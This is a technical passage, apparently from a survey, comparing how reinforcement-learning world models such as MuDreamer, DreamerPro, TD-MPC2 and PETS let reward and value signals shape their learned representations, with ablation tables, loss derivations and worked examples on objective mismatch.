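The difference is much larger when videos of driving cars play behind the robot. With these backgrounds, MuDreamer averaged 517.0, while Burchi and Timofte's reimplementation of DreamerV3 averaged 83.6, not far above the 47.9 of random actions. In Cup Catch, where the agent must swing a small ball into a cup, MuDreamer scored 904.5 and DreamerV3 27.9. The decoders' reconstructions show that DreamerV3 did worse because it kept the background and lost the robot's body, whereas MuDreamer kept the body and blurred the background or reduced it to a single colour. On plain backgrounds, MuDreamer's decoder could reconstruct the whole scene, so its losses do not remove all irrelevant detail when the model has room to keep it.

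Removing the new heads one at a time, on plain backgrounds, gave these averages:

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| MuDreamer | 784.7 | 849.6 |
| No value head | 628.8 | 745.6 |
| No action head | 648.0 | 810.8 |
| Neither head | 505.4 | 493.2 |

The mean falls by 156 without the value head, by 137 without the action head, and by 279 without both. The separate drops add up to roughly the joint drop, so the two heads probably train the encoder to capture different information. Action prediction helped most on tasks with rare rewards, such as Hopper Hop, where the reward and value heads get little training signal at first.

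### DreamerPro: a target that names no task

A loss can also replace pixel reconstruction without using the goal. *DreamerPro* (Deng, Jang and Ahn, 2021) modifies DreamerV2 to sort images into clusters around 2,500 learned reference vectors, called prototypes. Training uses two copies of each image, each shifted slightly at random. A slowly updated version of the encoder assigns both copies to prototypes, and a balancing step spreads the assignments evenly so that the encoder cannot put every image in the same cluster. The model learns to predict the assignment of one copy from the other, and to predict each copy's assignment from its latent state. Removing either prediction loss hurt performance.

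On six control tasks with plain backgrounds, DreamerPro averaged about 857 and Dreamer 774. With driving videos as backgrounds, DreamerPro averaged 562 and Dreamer 62. The video tests used an easier version of one task because every agent had scored close to zero on the original with videos.

The prototype loss does not use reward, but the agent's reward head still trains the encoder, and in the video experiments Deng and colleagues multiplied the reward loss by 1,000. As in the two-variable example, a larger weight on the reward loss pushes the encoder towards representing whatever the reward depends on. The prototype loss does not similarly favour the robot over the traffic. With as many prototypes as images in a training batch, it may even train the encoder to separate similar scenes by their backgrounds.

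Some of DreamerPro's resistance to distraction may therefore come from the reward multiplier, but not all of it can, because Dreamer had the same multiplier and still failed. Running DreamerPro on the videos with the ordinary reward weight would show how much the multiplier contributes. The same question applies to *MuDreamer*, which averaged 661 in a comparison on these six tasks for which Burchi and Timofte multiplied its reward loss by 100.

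### Reconstructing only what the designer marks

*Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier et al., 2024) keeps pixel reconstruction but changes the target image. A designer chooses the objects that matter for the task, such as the robot's body, and supplies one to ten example images with those objects marked. A segmentation model, a network that outlines objects in images, learns from these examples to mark the same objects in every frame. The world model still receives the full image but learns to reconstruct a version in which everything unmarked is black. The agent, called Segmentation Dreamer, otherwise largely follows DreamerV3, including the reward head.

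With exact masks from the simulator, the agent performed about as well on most of six control tasks with driving videos in the background as ordinary Dreamer does without the videos. It also learned a sparse-reward version of Cartpole Swingup, which none of the four earlier methods in the comparison learned. A mask helps there because it marks the cart and the pole before the agent has earned any reward.

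The target depends on the designer's idea of the task, which can be mistaken. For Cheetah Run, where a two-legged robot has to run, Kim and colleagues at first marked only the robot's body, and the agent did worse than Dreamer did without distractions. When they added the ground to the mask, the agent learned faster and came closer to Dreamer's distraction-free performance, presumably because the robot's movement depends on its contact with the ground. They also note that a designer cannot list every relevant object in a setting such as driving, where almost anything can be an obstacle.

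Segmentation models make mistakes too. If one misses a leg in some frames, the target shows black where the leg should be, and the encoder learns to leave the leg out. Kim and colleagues therefore added a head that predicts the mask itself from the latent state. Where this head marks a pixel as relevant and the segmentation model does not, training ignores the image error at that pixel. The head's only job is to identify doubtful targets, and a stop-gradient keeps its own error out of the latent state. They then removed the stop-gradient and compared average returns, shown here with standard errors:

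| Task | With stop-gradient | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 730 ± 75 | 439 ± 81 |
| Cartpole Swingup, sparse reward | 521 ± 92 | 112 ± 40 |
| Cheetah Run | 619 ± 35 | 376 ± 50 |
| Hopper Stand | 846 ± 27 | 587 ± 127 |
| Reacher Easy | 597 ± 97 | 273 ± 74 |
| Walker Run | 730 ± 13 | 407 ± 62 |

The average over the six tasks drops from 674 to 366, a large effect given that the head's target contains no reward and comes from almost the same source as the image target. Kim and colleagues observe that the predicted masks are coarse and lack details that matter for predicting movement. Another explanation may be that the mask head trains on every mask, including faulty ones, so errors filtered out of the image loss can still affect training through the mask loss. Repeating the test with exact masks would help distinguish these explanations, because it would remove the faulty masks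 and leave only the coarseness of the predictions.

In DreamerV2, by contrast, blocking the reward head's gradient hardly changed the typical score. Whether a head's target involves the goal therefore does not reliably predict how strongly the head shapes the latent state. Someone auditing a world model has to trace the gradient of every head, including those that seem merely auxiliary. The lower returns show only that the mask head made the latent state less useful for control, not that a goal reached the model through that head.

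### What each target depends on

On fixed data, the four targets depend on different things:

| Target | Reward | Policy | Designer's judgement of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Yes | Yes, the policies that collected the data | No |
| Past actions | No | Yes, the policies that collected the data | No |
| Masked image | No | No | Yes |
| Prototypes | No | No | No |

The table describes only the targets. MuDreamer, DreamerPro and Segmentation Dreamer also train the encoder through a reward head, so none has a goal-free world model. DreamerPro's random shifts also reflect a judgement that an object's exact position in the frame matters little, but a designer can make that judgement without knowing the task.

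Suppose a forklift sometimes crosses a warehouse robot's path. Training the encoder to predict past actions does little to make it represent the forklift, because the forklift's position does not help identify the robot's own last command. Training it to predict value does so only if the forklift affected the rewards that earlier policies earned. A masked image includes the forklift if the designer marked it, and prototypes include it if it changes the image enough to change the cluster, whether or not it matters. Each target can therefore leave the model inaccurate about different things. These errors are not systematically biased towards the goal, because predicting a better outcome than the data show does not in itself lower any of the four losses.

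Action targets can work without any reward in training. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses action prediction in place of reward labels, and *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) applies a related loss to recorded data without rewards. The latter also identifies a weakness in predicting actions by squared error. Suppose a motor command is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, and the next image shows whether the robot moved but not in which direction. The average command is zero in both cases, so a head that predicts the average gains nothing from the image. The contrastive loss trains the model to pick the real command out of several plausible ones, so encoding whether the robot moved lowers the loss.

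At the opposite extreme, the reward can define what is relevant. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) train the latent state to predict the reward, and to predict the next latent state as well as the full history of observations would. Their ideal is a bisimulation, a grouping of histories in which two histories belong together only if every action gives them the same distribution of rewards and the same probability of moving to each group. Histories from two corridors that differ only in their wallpaper could share a group. Negating every reward leaves the valid groupings unchanged, so this target also reflects which differences affect the reward, not which outcomes are good. Their agent had the highest mean return on a set of control tasks with strong visual distractions. Freed and colleagues note that their proofs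 do not guarantee that the model discards anything, since a latent state that keeps the whole history also meets the requirement. The pressure to discard information comes from the latent state's limited capacity, as in the two-variable example.

### Closer comparisons

Most of these results come from agents that gathered their own data and differed in several ways at once. Work from 2026 removes some of these differences.

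In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) compared several targets on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft with a score that favours unlocking new achievements. Their agent predicts the encoder's features for the next image instead of its pixels. It scored 16.2%, about the same as DreamerV3 (14.5%), while MuDreamer scored 7.3% and DreamerPro, in another group's test, 4.7%. Hauri and Zenke attribute MuDreamer's result to the weak signal that actions provide in Crafter. The ranking of targets evidently depends on the environment, since MuDreamer had scored far above DreamerV3 on control tasks with video backgrounds.

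When Hauri and Zenke blocked the reward head's gradient, their agent's score fell to 12.7%. The reward signal may matter more when pixel reconstruction no longer trains the encoder, though the change of game could also explain the contrast with DreamerV2. Without the feature-prediction loss, the score was 3.2%, so the reward head could not make up for its absence in Crafter, where rewards are sparse.

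A loss that excludes reward can be enough to train a world model for good control in some environments. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of Dreamer models trained by reconstruction, by predicting the features of the next image, or by matching the latent state to the features of the current image. During pretraining, agents explored out of curiosity or for other rewards unrelated to the task, and stop-gradients kept both these rewards and the task reward from training the world model. On control tasks with joint positions as input, many of the reconstruction-based models supported policies as good as those of agents trained on the task. In Craftax, a fast reimplementation of Crafter, the best model reached 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task.

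Reconstruction generally outperformed the other two losses, but Keller and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate the loss, because other components also differed and each agent collected its own experience. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) isolates the loss better by giving three agents the same planner, reward loss and transition loss, and changing only the target that trains the representation. However, all three agents keep the reward loss, so the study compares what each target adds to it.

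*VPFlow* (2026) comes closest to a test on equal data. It trains one model to predict value and another to predict its own next latent state, using the same recorded datasets, and then plans towards goals with each. The model that predicted latent states had lower state-prediction error but produced worse plans. On one dataset, its encoder collapsed to a latent state that was trivial to predict, and the agent never reached the goal. This is weaker evidence for value prediction than it seems, because the architecture had no safeguard against collapse, such as MuDreamer's batch normalisation. The value target in this comparison therefore both gave the encoder information about the task and stopped it from collapsing.

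Planning success also doesn't measure how accurate a model's predictions are. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) measures this directly for three video models with equal training budgets, whose latent states come from reconstruction, action prediction or latent prediction. After 200,000 updates, the action-prediction model still outperformed the reconstruction model in all four test conditions. The latent-prediction model's frames were closer to the real ones on two measures of visual similarity, but had larger pixel errors on familiar kinds of data. These results come from only two training seeds, but they suggest that a target tied to the agent's actions need not make a model's predictions less accurate overall.

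## TD-MPC and TD-MPC2: an encoder trained partly by value estimates

*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) introduced TD-MPC, an agent that controls simulated robots, and *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) made it larger and more stable. In both versions, the encoder learns from errors in predicting the next latent state, the reward and the value, and the last two depend on the goal. Neither version predicts images or other raw observations. The values that train the encoder are those of the agent's current policy, which is learning to raise them, whereas MuDreamer's value head trains the encoder on the returns of the policies that collected the data.

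### How TD-MPC2 chooses an action

TD-MPC is named after temporal-difference (TD) learning and model-predictive control (MPC). TD learning trains a value estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted value estimate of the next state. MPC plans a few steps ahead, takes only the first action, and then plans again from the new state.

TD-MPC2 has five learned parts. The encoder $h$ turns an observation $s$ into a latent state $z$ of 512 numbers. The latent dynamics network $d$ takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state, as Dreamer's transition predictor does. A reward head $R$ predicts the immediate reward. A set of five value heads $Q$ estimates the return from taking a given action and then following the policy, and the policy head $p$ proposes an action with a high value. Most of the observations are measurements such as joint positions rather than images,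 so the encoder can be small. In one configuration, the value heads hold 59% of the 5.4 million parameters and the encoder holds 3%.

To choose an action, the agent encodes the current observation and samples 512 sequences of actions, 24 of them from the policy head. It runs each sequence through the dynamics network and scores it by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{2}\gamma^t R(z_t,a_t)+\gamma^3 Q(z_3,a_3).$$

It then shifts its sampling towards the 64 best sequences, repeats the procedure six times and carries out the first action. The value term estimates the rewards after the third step, so the agent can pursue a distant reward with a short search. The search compares scores without computing gradients, so it can change the model only through the experience it collects.

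### The joint loss and where its gradients stop

During training, the program draws a short stretch of recorded experience and encodes only its first observation. The dynamics network produces the later latent states from the recorded actions. With the published coefficients, the TD-MPC2 loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{3}0.5^{t}\Big(20\,\big\|d(z_t,a_t)-\mathrm{sg}(h(s_{t+1}))\big\|^2+0.1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t,r_t)+0.1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t,q_t)\Big)\Big].$$

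The first term is the latent consistency loss, which compares the predicted next latent state with the encoding of the observation that actually followed. CE is the cross-entropy between the probabilities that a head assigns to 101 bins and the target. The value target is

$$q_t=r_t+\gamma\,\bar Q\big(z_{t+1},p(z_{t+1})\big),$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the value heads. The 2022 version uses squared errors for all three terms.

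| Loss | Weight in TD-MPC | Weight in TD-MPC2 | Parts it updates | Held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent consistency | 2 | 20 | Encoder, dynamics | Encoding of the next observation |
| Reward | 0.5 | 0.1 | Encoder, dynamics, reward head | Recorded reward |
| Value | 0.1 | 0.1 | Encoder, dynamics, value heads | Value target |
| Policy | Separate loss | Separate loss | Policy head | All other parts |

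The reward and value errors train the dynamics network as well as the encoder. An error in the value predicted three steps ahead passes back through the dynamics network three times before it reaches the encoder.

The policy's loss, like that of Dreamer's actor, could bias the model if its gradients reached the encoder. Hansen and colleagues prevent this by using the loss to update only the policy head's parameters, and the 2022 version also puts a stop-gradient on the latent state that the policy head receives. The policy still affects the encoder's training because $p$ picks the action in the value target.

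How much each term affects the encoder depends on its scale as well as its weight, which is 20 for consistency and 0.1 for value. TD-MPC2 divides its latent state into 64 groups of eight numbers, and a normalisation step called SimNorm makes the numbers in each group positive with a sum of one. The squared distance between two latent states is therefore at most 2 per group, which gives at most 128 in total, or 0.25 as an average over the 512 numbers. A value head that spreads its probability evenly over the 101 bins has a cross-entropy of ln 101, about 4.6. If the code averages over the numbers in the latent state, the weighted consistency term is at most 5, and the weighted value term starts at about 0.46. Their ratio is then at most 11 at the start, compared with 200 for the weights alone. The gradients may have a different ratio, and measuring each term's gradient at the encoder would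 show how much each contributes.

In the 2022 version, value estimates also affect which data the model trains on. Hansen and colleagues used prioritised replay, which samples a stretch of experience more often when its value loss is high. Even the consistency term, which contains no reward, therefore tends to train the model more on situations whose values are hard to predict. TD-MPC2 samples experience uniformly, which removes this influence.

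### Why the consistency target needs a stop-gradient

An encoder that maps every observation to the same point would reduce the consistency loss to zero. MuDreamer prevents this collapse with batch normalisation. The 2022 version of TD-MPC prevents it by computing the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, while TD-MPC2 uses the current encoder with a stop-gradient.

A model with two adjustable numbers shows why this helps. Let the observation $x$ have mean zero and variance 1, and let the next observation $x'$ have the same mean and variance and a correlation of 0.5 with $x$. The encoder computes $z=wx$, and the dynamics network predicts $kz$ as the next latent state. The expected loss is

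$$\mathbb{E}\big[(kwx-wx')^2\big]=w^2(k^2-k+1).$$

The best $k$ is 0.5 for any nonzero $w$, and the loss is then $0.75w^2$. If the gradient passes through both the prediction and the target, its value with respect to $w$ is $1.5w$, so training shrinks $w$ towards zero. With a stop-gradient on the target, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[2(kwx-wx')\,kx\big]=2wk(k-0.5),$$

which is zero at $k=0.5$. The encoder stops changing, and the latent state keeps its information about $x$.

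The protection depends on an accurate dynamics network. If $k$ has random errors around 0.5 with variance $\sigma^2$, the average gradient is $2w\sigma^2$, so the encoder shrinks again, though slowly when the errors are small.

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for linear encoders with many features. The proof assumes that the target has a stop-gradient, that the latent predictor is always optimal for the current encoder, and that training steps are infinitely small. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ then stays constant, where each column of $\Phi$ gives the value of one feature in every state. The columns can rotate together, but their lengths and the angles between them do not change, so two features that start out different cannot become identical. In 100 runs on randomly generated environments, two features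 stayed nearly at right angles when the target had a stop-gradient and the predictor was optimal. They began to align when Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor.

TD-MPC2 satisfies these conditions only roughly, because its networks are nonlinear and its dynamics network is never exactly optimal. The theory favours a slower encoder, and TD-MPC2's encoder does learn at a third of the rate of the other parts, though Hansen and colleagues may have chosen that rate for another reason. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, likewise says that the proof that frozen targets prevent collapse applies only to linear encoders.

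Tang and colleagues also describe which features the loss selects. If the transition matrix is symmetric, starting states are evenly distributed, and the initial features are orthogonal and equal in length, training moves the encoder towards the features whose next value the current state predicts best. These are the eigenvectors of the transition matrix whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Training may stop before reaching them, as in their two-state example. Even with the guarantee against collapse, a one-dimensional latent state can keep its length but be identical for every state, because a constant feature is perfectly predictable. With several orthogonal features, at most one can be constant.

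This analysis does not use rewards, but its transition matrix is specific to one policy, so the agent's behaviour partly determines which features are predictable. TD-MPC's dynamics network reduces this dependence by taking the action as an input, though the policy still affects the mix of situations in the recorded data.

In the full TD-MPC loss, the reward and value terms also help prevent collapse, because a model whose encoder maps every observation to one point cannot predict different rewards for different states. Without the stop-gradient, the encoder would therefore probably collapse only partially, keeping the features that reward and value depend on while the consistency term shrinks the rest. This would probably make the latent state more specific to the goal, even though the consistency term, where the stop-gradient is applied, contains no reward.

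Removing the reward head, on the other hand, need not remove reward information from the latent state. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, prove that an encoder satisfies a reward-prediction condition whenever its latent state predicts the distribution of its own successor and supports the optimal values $Q^*$. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid z,a]=Q^*(z,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(z',a')\big].$$

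If an action has a value of 10, the best value in the next state is also 10, and the discount is 0.9, the reward must be 10 − 9 = 1. Without the reward loss, TD-MPC2's value loss would therefore still train the encoder to represent what determines the reward. Ni and colleagues prove this for exact optimal values, which a trained agent only approximates.

### Ablations and later agents

Hansen and colleagues tested the consistency loss in 2022 on 15 control tasks with five runs each. They compared it with no additional loss, with reconstruction of the observation, and with a contrastive loss. Reward and value prediction trained the model in all four versions, so the version with no additional loss resembled MuZero. Reconstruction and the contrastive loss both improved on that version, and the consistency loss gave the most even results across tasks. Hansen and colleagues published the comparison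 as learning curves without a table of scores, so the differences are hard to state precisely. The observations were joint measurements with little irrelevant detail, so the test also shows little about how well each loss works when observations contain more of it. The ablations in TD-MPC2 vary the policy's training method, the normalisation, the form of the reward and value losses, and the number of value heads, but not the consistency loss.

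Results from a different agent suggest that a consistency loss does not always help. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) adds latent self-prediction to a critic that trains only on fresh experience from the current policy. The added loss was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper suggests that this loss may help the critic retain information when rewards provide little signal.

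Later agents have changed which losses train the encoder, and they differ in whether the value loss is one of them. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) keeps the value loss and uses it to train several dynamics heads, so each head learns to produce latent states that give accurate values. The gradient also reaches the encoder, while the value target is treated as a constant. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) trains the encoder jointly with the dynamics and reward models, and learns the policy and values from the resulting discrete codes.

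MR.Q, the agent in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), similarly trains its encoder separately from its value function and policy. The encoder learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode ends. The value function still influences the encoder indirectly, because MR.Q samples transitions with large value errors more often, as the first TD-MPC did.

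*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026) removes MR.Q's encoder losses one at a time. The full agent's return was 10,492. It was 10,455 without the reward loss and 10,630 without the dynamics loss, differences well within the spread between runs. When all encoder losses were removed, the features stayed random and the return fell to 2,987. Either the reward loss or the dynamics loss was therefore enough for this task, at least alongside the loss for predicting the end of an episode, which both reduced versions kept. The spacecraft received a useful reward at every step, and the paper cautions that sparse rewards might give a different result.

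### Negating the rewards

On fixed data, the consistency term passes the sign-reversal test because it contains no reward. The reward term passes for the same reason Dreamer's reward head does. The value term fails because its targets depend on a policy that learns to maximise value.

If the policy head finds the best action in every state, the original target is $r+\gamma\max_a Q(z',a)$. If every reward changes sign, the policy learns to choose the actions that were previously worst. The new target is then the negative of the lowest return the agent could have obtained under the original rewards, not the negative of the highest. Because the two targets differ by more than their sign, the encoder receives different gradients in the two runs.

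Reversing the rewards weakened the critic's signal to the encoder in the example of the lamp at the fork, but it can also remove the signal entirely. Suppose a warehouse robot drives ten steps towards a parcel and can read its label the whole way. Lifting a parcel gives a reward of 4 if the label is red and 9 if it is blue, and leaving it gives nothing. If we ignore discounting, the value at the start of the drive is 4 or 9. If the two labels are equally common and the latent state omits the colour, the best single estimate is 6.5, with an average squared error of 6.25. The value loss therefore trains the encoder to represent the colour. If the rewards are negated, the best policy is to leave every parcel, so the value at the start is zero for both colours and the value loss does not train the encoder to distinguish them.

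The difference is smaller near the parcel. If the dataset contains lifts of both kinds, the reward and value heads must predict 4 and 9 in one run and −4 and −9 in the other, so both runs train the encoder to represent the colour there. The direction of the goal matters at the start of the drive because the reward is beyond the few steps the training loss covers, and the value estimate depends on what the policy will do later.

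Accurate value estimates still give a lower loss than inflated ones, so an encoder that led the value head to predict 9 for a red parcel would increase the loss. As in DreamerV3, the preference for higher returns enters through the policy that the value heads evaluate, so accuracy is likely to be uneven. TD-MPC2's target also uses the policy head, not the search that chooses the agent's actions, as the loss in *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) makes explicit. The search outperforms the policy head on complex tasks, so the encoder learns to support values for a somewhat weaker agent than the one that acts.

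With a fixed policy, only one detail makes TD-MPC2 fail the sign-reversal test, slightly and in the direction of pessimism. Its target uses the lower of the value estimates from two heads, chosen at random from five. If the estimates are 4 and 6, the target uses 4. With the signs reversed, they are −4 and −6, and the target uses −6 rather than −4.

Hansen and colleagues take the lower estimate to reduce a bias in the targets. When a policy maximises estimates that contain errors, it tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. If two actions are both worth 5 and their estimates are 4 and 6, the policy picks the second, and the target is 1 too high. This biases predictions in the direction of the planner's goal, even though the value loss only measures error.

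The search can exploit the same errors. For a 19-million-parameter TD-MPC2 agent trained on fixed data, Hansen and colleagues penalised action sequences on which the value heads disagreed. The average score rose from 56.5 to 62.0 with a moderate penalty but fell to 44.1 with a strong one. The improvement is consistent with the search having chosen some plans because their values were inflated, though avoiding unfamiliar situations could also have helped for other reasons.

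Inflated values could in principle affect the dynamics too. If the value target is too high, the value loss can fall when the dynamics network predicts a latent state with a higher estimated value. The effect may be small, because the value heads can usually fit the target by themselves and the consistency term penalises latent states that differ from the real ones. Neither TD-MPC paper measures whether errors in the predicted latent states tend to favour high returns. An experimenter could check this by comparing the agent's value estimate for a predicted latent state with its estimate for the encoding of the observation that actually followed.

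### Reuse under a different reward

An encoder or dynamics network strongly shaped by value estimates should be less useful for a task with a different reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes this point about models trained only on value targets, since nothing in their training keeps them accurate once the policy changes. TD-MPC also uses a consistency loss, so how well it transfers is an empirical question.

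Hansen and colleagues trained the 2022 agent to walk and then to run, once with a two-legged robot and once with a four-legged one. Agents that had already learned to walk needed considerably less training to learn to run than agents trained from scratch. Freezing the encoder while the agents learned to run made little difference, but freezing the dynamics network as well slowed learning substantially. Hansen and colleagues infer that the dynamics network had learned more task-specific behaviour than the encoder.

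The training data could also explain this result. An agent that learns to walk records few fast movements, so a dynamics network trained on its experience would probably predict running badly even without reward or value gradients. Training two dynamics networks on the same walking data, one with those gradients and one without, would separate the two explanations. The encoder's success also came on a fairly easy test, because walking and running involve the same body and depend on many of the same measurements. Hansen and colleagues expect general-purpose models to benefit more from unrelated tasks in the same environment.

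TD-MPC2 extends the approach to many rewards. Hansen and colleagues trained agents of different sizes, each on all 80 tasks, using a fixed set of 545 million transitions from the replay buffers of 240 single-task agents. The average score out of 100 rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 49.5 with 5 million and 70.6 with 317 million. One model can therefore support many goals if it has enough capacity. At about the same capacity, agents trained on 15 tasks scored higher than agents trained on 80, as one would expect if tasks compete for capacity. These scores do not measure transfer, because the training data included every task's reward.

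The multitask agent also has a direct path from the goal to the predictions, because all five of its parts, including the encoder and the dynamics network, receive a learned vector that identifies the task. Dreamer 4's attention mask blocks this path. In TD-MPC2, the same arm position and motor command could lead to different predicted latent states when the task is to open a door than when it is to close it. The vector helps with prediction because the tasks involve different robots and objects. Hansen and colleagues found that similar vectors corresponded more closely to similar bodies and objects than to similar objectives, which suggests that the model uses the vector largely to identify the physical system. They did not test whether changing only the task vector changes the predicted dynamics.

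Hansen and colleagues did test transfer to new tasks. After pretraining on 70 tasks, a 19-million-parameter agent learned each of ten others from 20,000 steps of new experience. On average, it performed about twice as well as an agent trained from scratch, though the benefit varied between tasks. Each new task started with the vector of a similar one. Cheetah Run, for example, started with the vector for Cheetah Run Backwards, even though the two objectives are nearly opposite. The whole network was updated while learning the new tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the encoder, the dynamics network or the heads carried over. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later overview, still lists multitask transfer as an open problem.

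A more direct test comes from an agent whose reward changes while it learns. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) presents MPAIL2, which infers its reward from observations of a task being done. The inferred reward changes quickly early in training and then settles. MPAIL2 trains its encoder by latent prediction alone and blocks the reward and value gradients. The paper also reports an ablation that lets those gradients into the encoder, as TD-MPC2 does, and rescales them at every update to match the size of the latent-prediction gradient. That version failed, while MPAIL2 did not. The rescaling may have given the reward and value losses more influence than they have in TD-MPC2, and an early inferred reward can be wrong as well as different from later ones. The result is still the clearest evidence here that an encoder shaped by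 one reward can hinder the agent when the reward changes.

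## PETS: a reward-free dynamics model tuned by the return it earns

The world model in PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) has no encoder, reward head or critic, so unlike in Dreamer and TD-MPC, the developer does not have to decide which gradients may reach an encoder. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained this model only to predict the next state. A goal can therefore influence the model only through the data or through someone's choice among trained models.

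### How PETS learns and plans

The state $s$ is a list of measurements, such as joint angles and speeds. Five neural networks each take a state and an action $a$ and output a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_\theta$ for the next state. Each network trains on its own random resample of the recorded transitions and minimises

$$\sum_n\Big(\big[\mu_\theta(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big]^\top\Sigma_\theta^{-1}(s_n,a_n)\big[\mu_\theta(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big]+\log\det\Sigma_\theta(s_n,a_n)\Big).$$

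The first term is the squared error relative to the predicted uncertainty, and the second discourages the network from predicting a large uncertainty everywhere. If the state is a single number and the predicted mean is off by 2, the loss is 4 for a predicted variance of 1, 4.65 for a variance of 100, and 2.39 for a variance of 4, which equals the squared error.

To score a sequence of actions, PETS starts 20 simulated copies of the current state and advances each with one of the five networks. It applies the task's reward function to the predicted states and averages the total reward across the copies. PETS searches and replans much as TD-MPC2 does, using the cross-entropy method. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for forward speed. With the default settings for this task, the search runs for five rounds of 500 sequences, each 30 actions long, and PETS uses the best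 50 to guide the next round. After each attempt at the task, PETS adds the new transitions to its dataset and retrains the networks.

Chua and colleagues describe the dynamics model as "reward-independent" and expect it to generalise to new tasks in the same environment. The description is accurate for the loss, and on fixed data the model trivially passes the sign-reversal test. But Chua and colleagues chose the type of model by the final performance of the whole agent. They compared single networks with ensembles, and networks that predict a distribution with networks that predict a single point. Ensembles that predict distributions did best on every task except Cartpole, so PETS uses them. This is a mild form of model selection because they chose one general design for four tasks.

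### Better predictions without better decisions

A developer could keep the goal out entirely by choosing the model with the lowest prediction error. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* why this can give poor results. They use the term "objective mismatch" for training a model on one objective, the likelihood of the next state, in the hope of improving another, the return.

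They trained 1,000 PETS models on Cartpole and 2,400 on HalfCheetah, and measured the average return over ten trials with each model. They also measured how much probability each model assigned to the recorded next states in three datasets. One came from expert behaviour, one from PETS itself, and one covered the whole range of states and actions. If better predictions always led to better decisions, likelihood and return would be perfectly correlated. Lambert and colleagues found these correlations:

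| Data used to measure likelihood | Cartpole | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert behaviour | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Collected by PETS | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole range of states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.59, leaves about two-thirds of the variance in return unexplained. In Cartpole, accuracy over the whole range of states predicts return poorly, probably because a successful agent visits only a small part of that range. These figures do not show that accuracy is unimportant, since the models all came from the same training method and a very inaccurate model would still lead to bad plans.

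The two objectives can also favour different checkpoints of the same model. Lambert and colleagues trained Cartpole models on the dataset that covered the whole range and ran the planner after every pass through the data. For the models that predict distributions, the return peaked and later fell, while the validation loss was still slowly improving after 500 passes. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would therefore miss the one with the highest return. Studies from 2026 examine this problem in visual world models.

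In their most informative experiment on this question, they deliberately made a model worse for planning. They started with a Cartpole model that earned a return of 176 and changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. A gradient-free search tried many small changes and favoured those that lowered the return, with a large penalty if the likelihood on validation data fell. The return dropped to 98, while the likelihood slightly improved. The altered model led to similar plans except at one point, about 25 steps into the trial.

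This was a single model on a simple task, but it shows that a score outside the training loss can change how a model affects decisions without the change showing up in the usual measure of accuracy. A developer who searched for higher returns could probably change a model with just as little effect on that measure. Ordinary tuning is much less precise, since it changes a few settings and compares the results instead of searching over thousands of parameters.

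Lambert and colleagues also tried to reduce the mismatch. Likelihood correlated more strongly with return when they measured it on stretches of consecutive steps instead of randomly shuffled transitions. This remedy still chooses the model without using reward. They also tried giving transitions close to an expert's path more weight in the loss. This helped when data were scarce, but it made the loss depend on the goal and requires knowing a good path in advance.

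Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed later solutions in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and still considered the best way to train such models an open question. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often tolerable when an agent has a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

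### What choosing by return can favour

Selecting a model by return can favour a biased one. In a small example, a robot stands four metres from a target worth 10 points. Each step moves it one metre and deducts 1 point, and its planner looks only three steps ahead. With an accurate model, the planner finds no plan that reaches the target, so the robot stays still and earns nothing. A second model wrongly predicts 1.5 metres per step, so the planner finds a three-step plan. The robot sets off and reaches the target in four steps, for a return of 10 − 4 = 6. A developer who selects by return keeps the second model, even though it consistently overestimates progress towards the target.

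The error helps only because the planner doesn't look far enough ahead. If the planner looked four steps ahead, the accurate model would also earn 6. Selection by return can also favour a model that is accurate where the task needs it. This is probably more common, because optimistic errors usually lead to bad plans. The score is what the agent earns in the environment, so a model cannot raise it just by predicting high rewards.

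The whole process fails the sign-reversal test even though the training loss passes it. Suppose a developer trains 40 models on the same recordings. If every reward changes sign, training still produces the same 40 models, but the developer may keep a different one.

### Tuning PETS on its return

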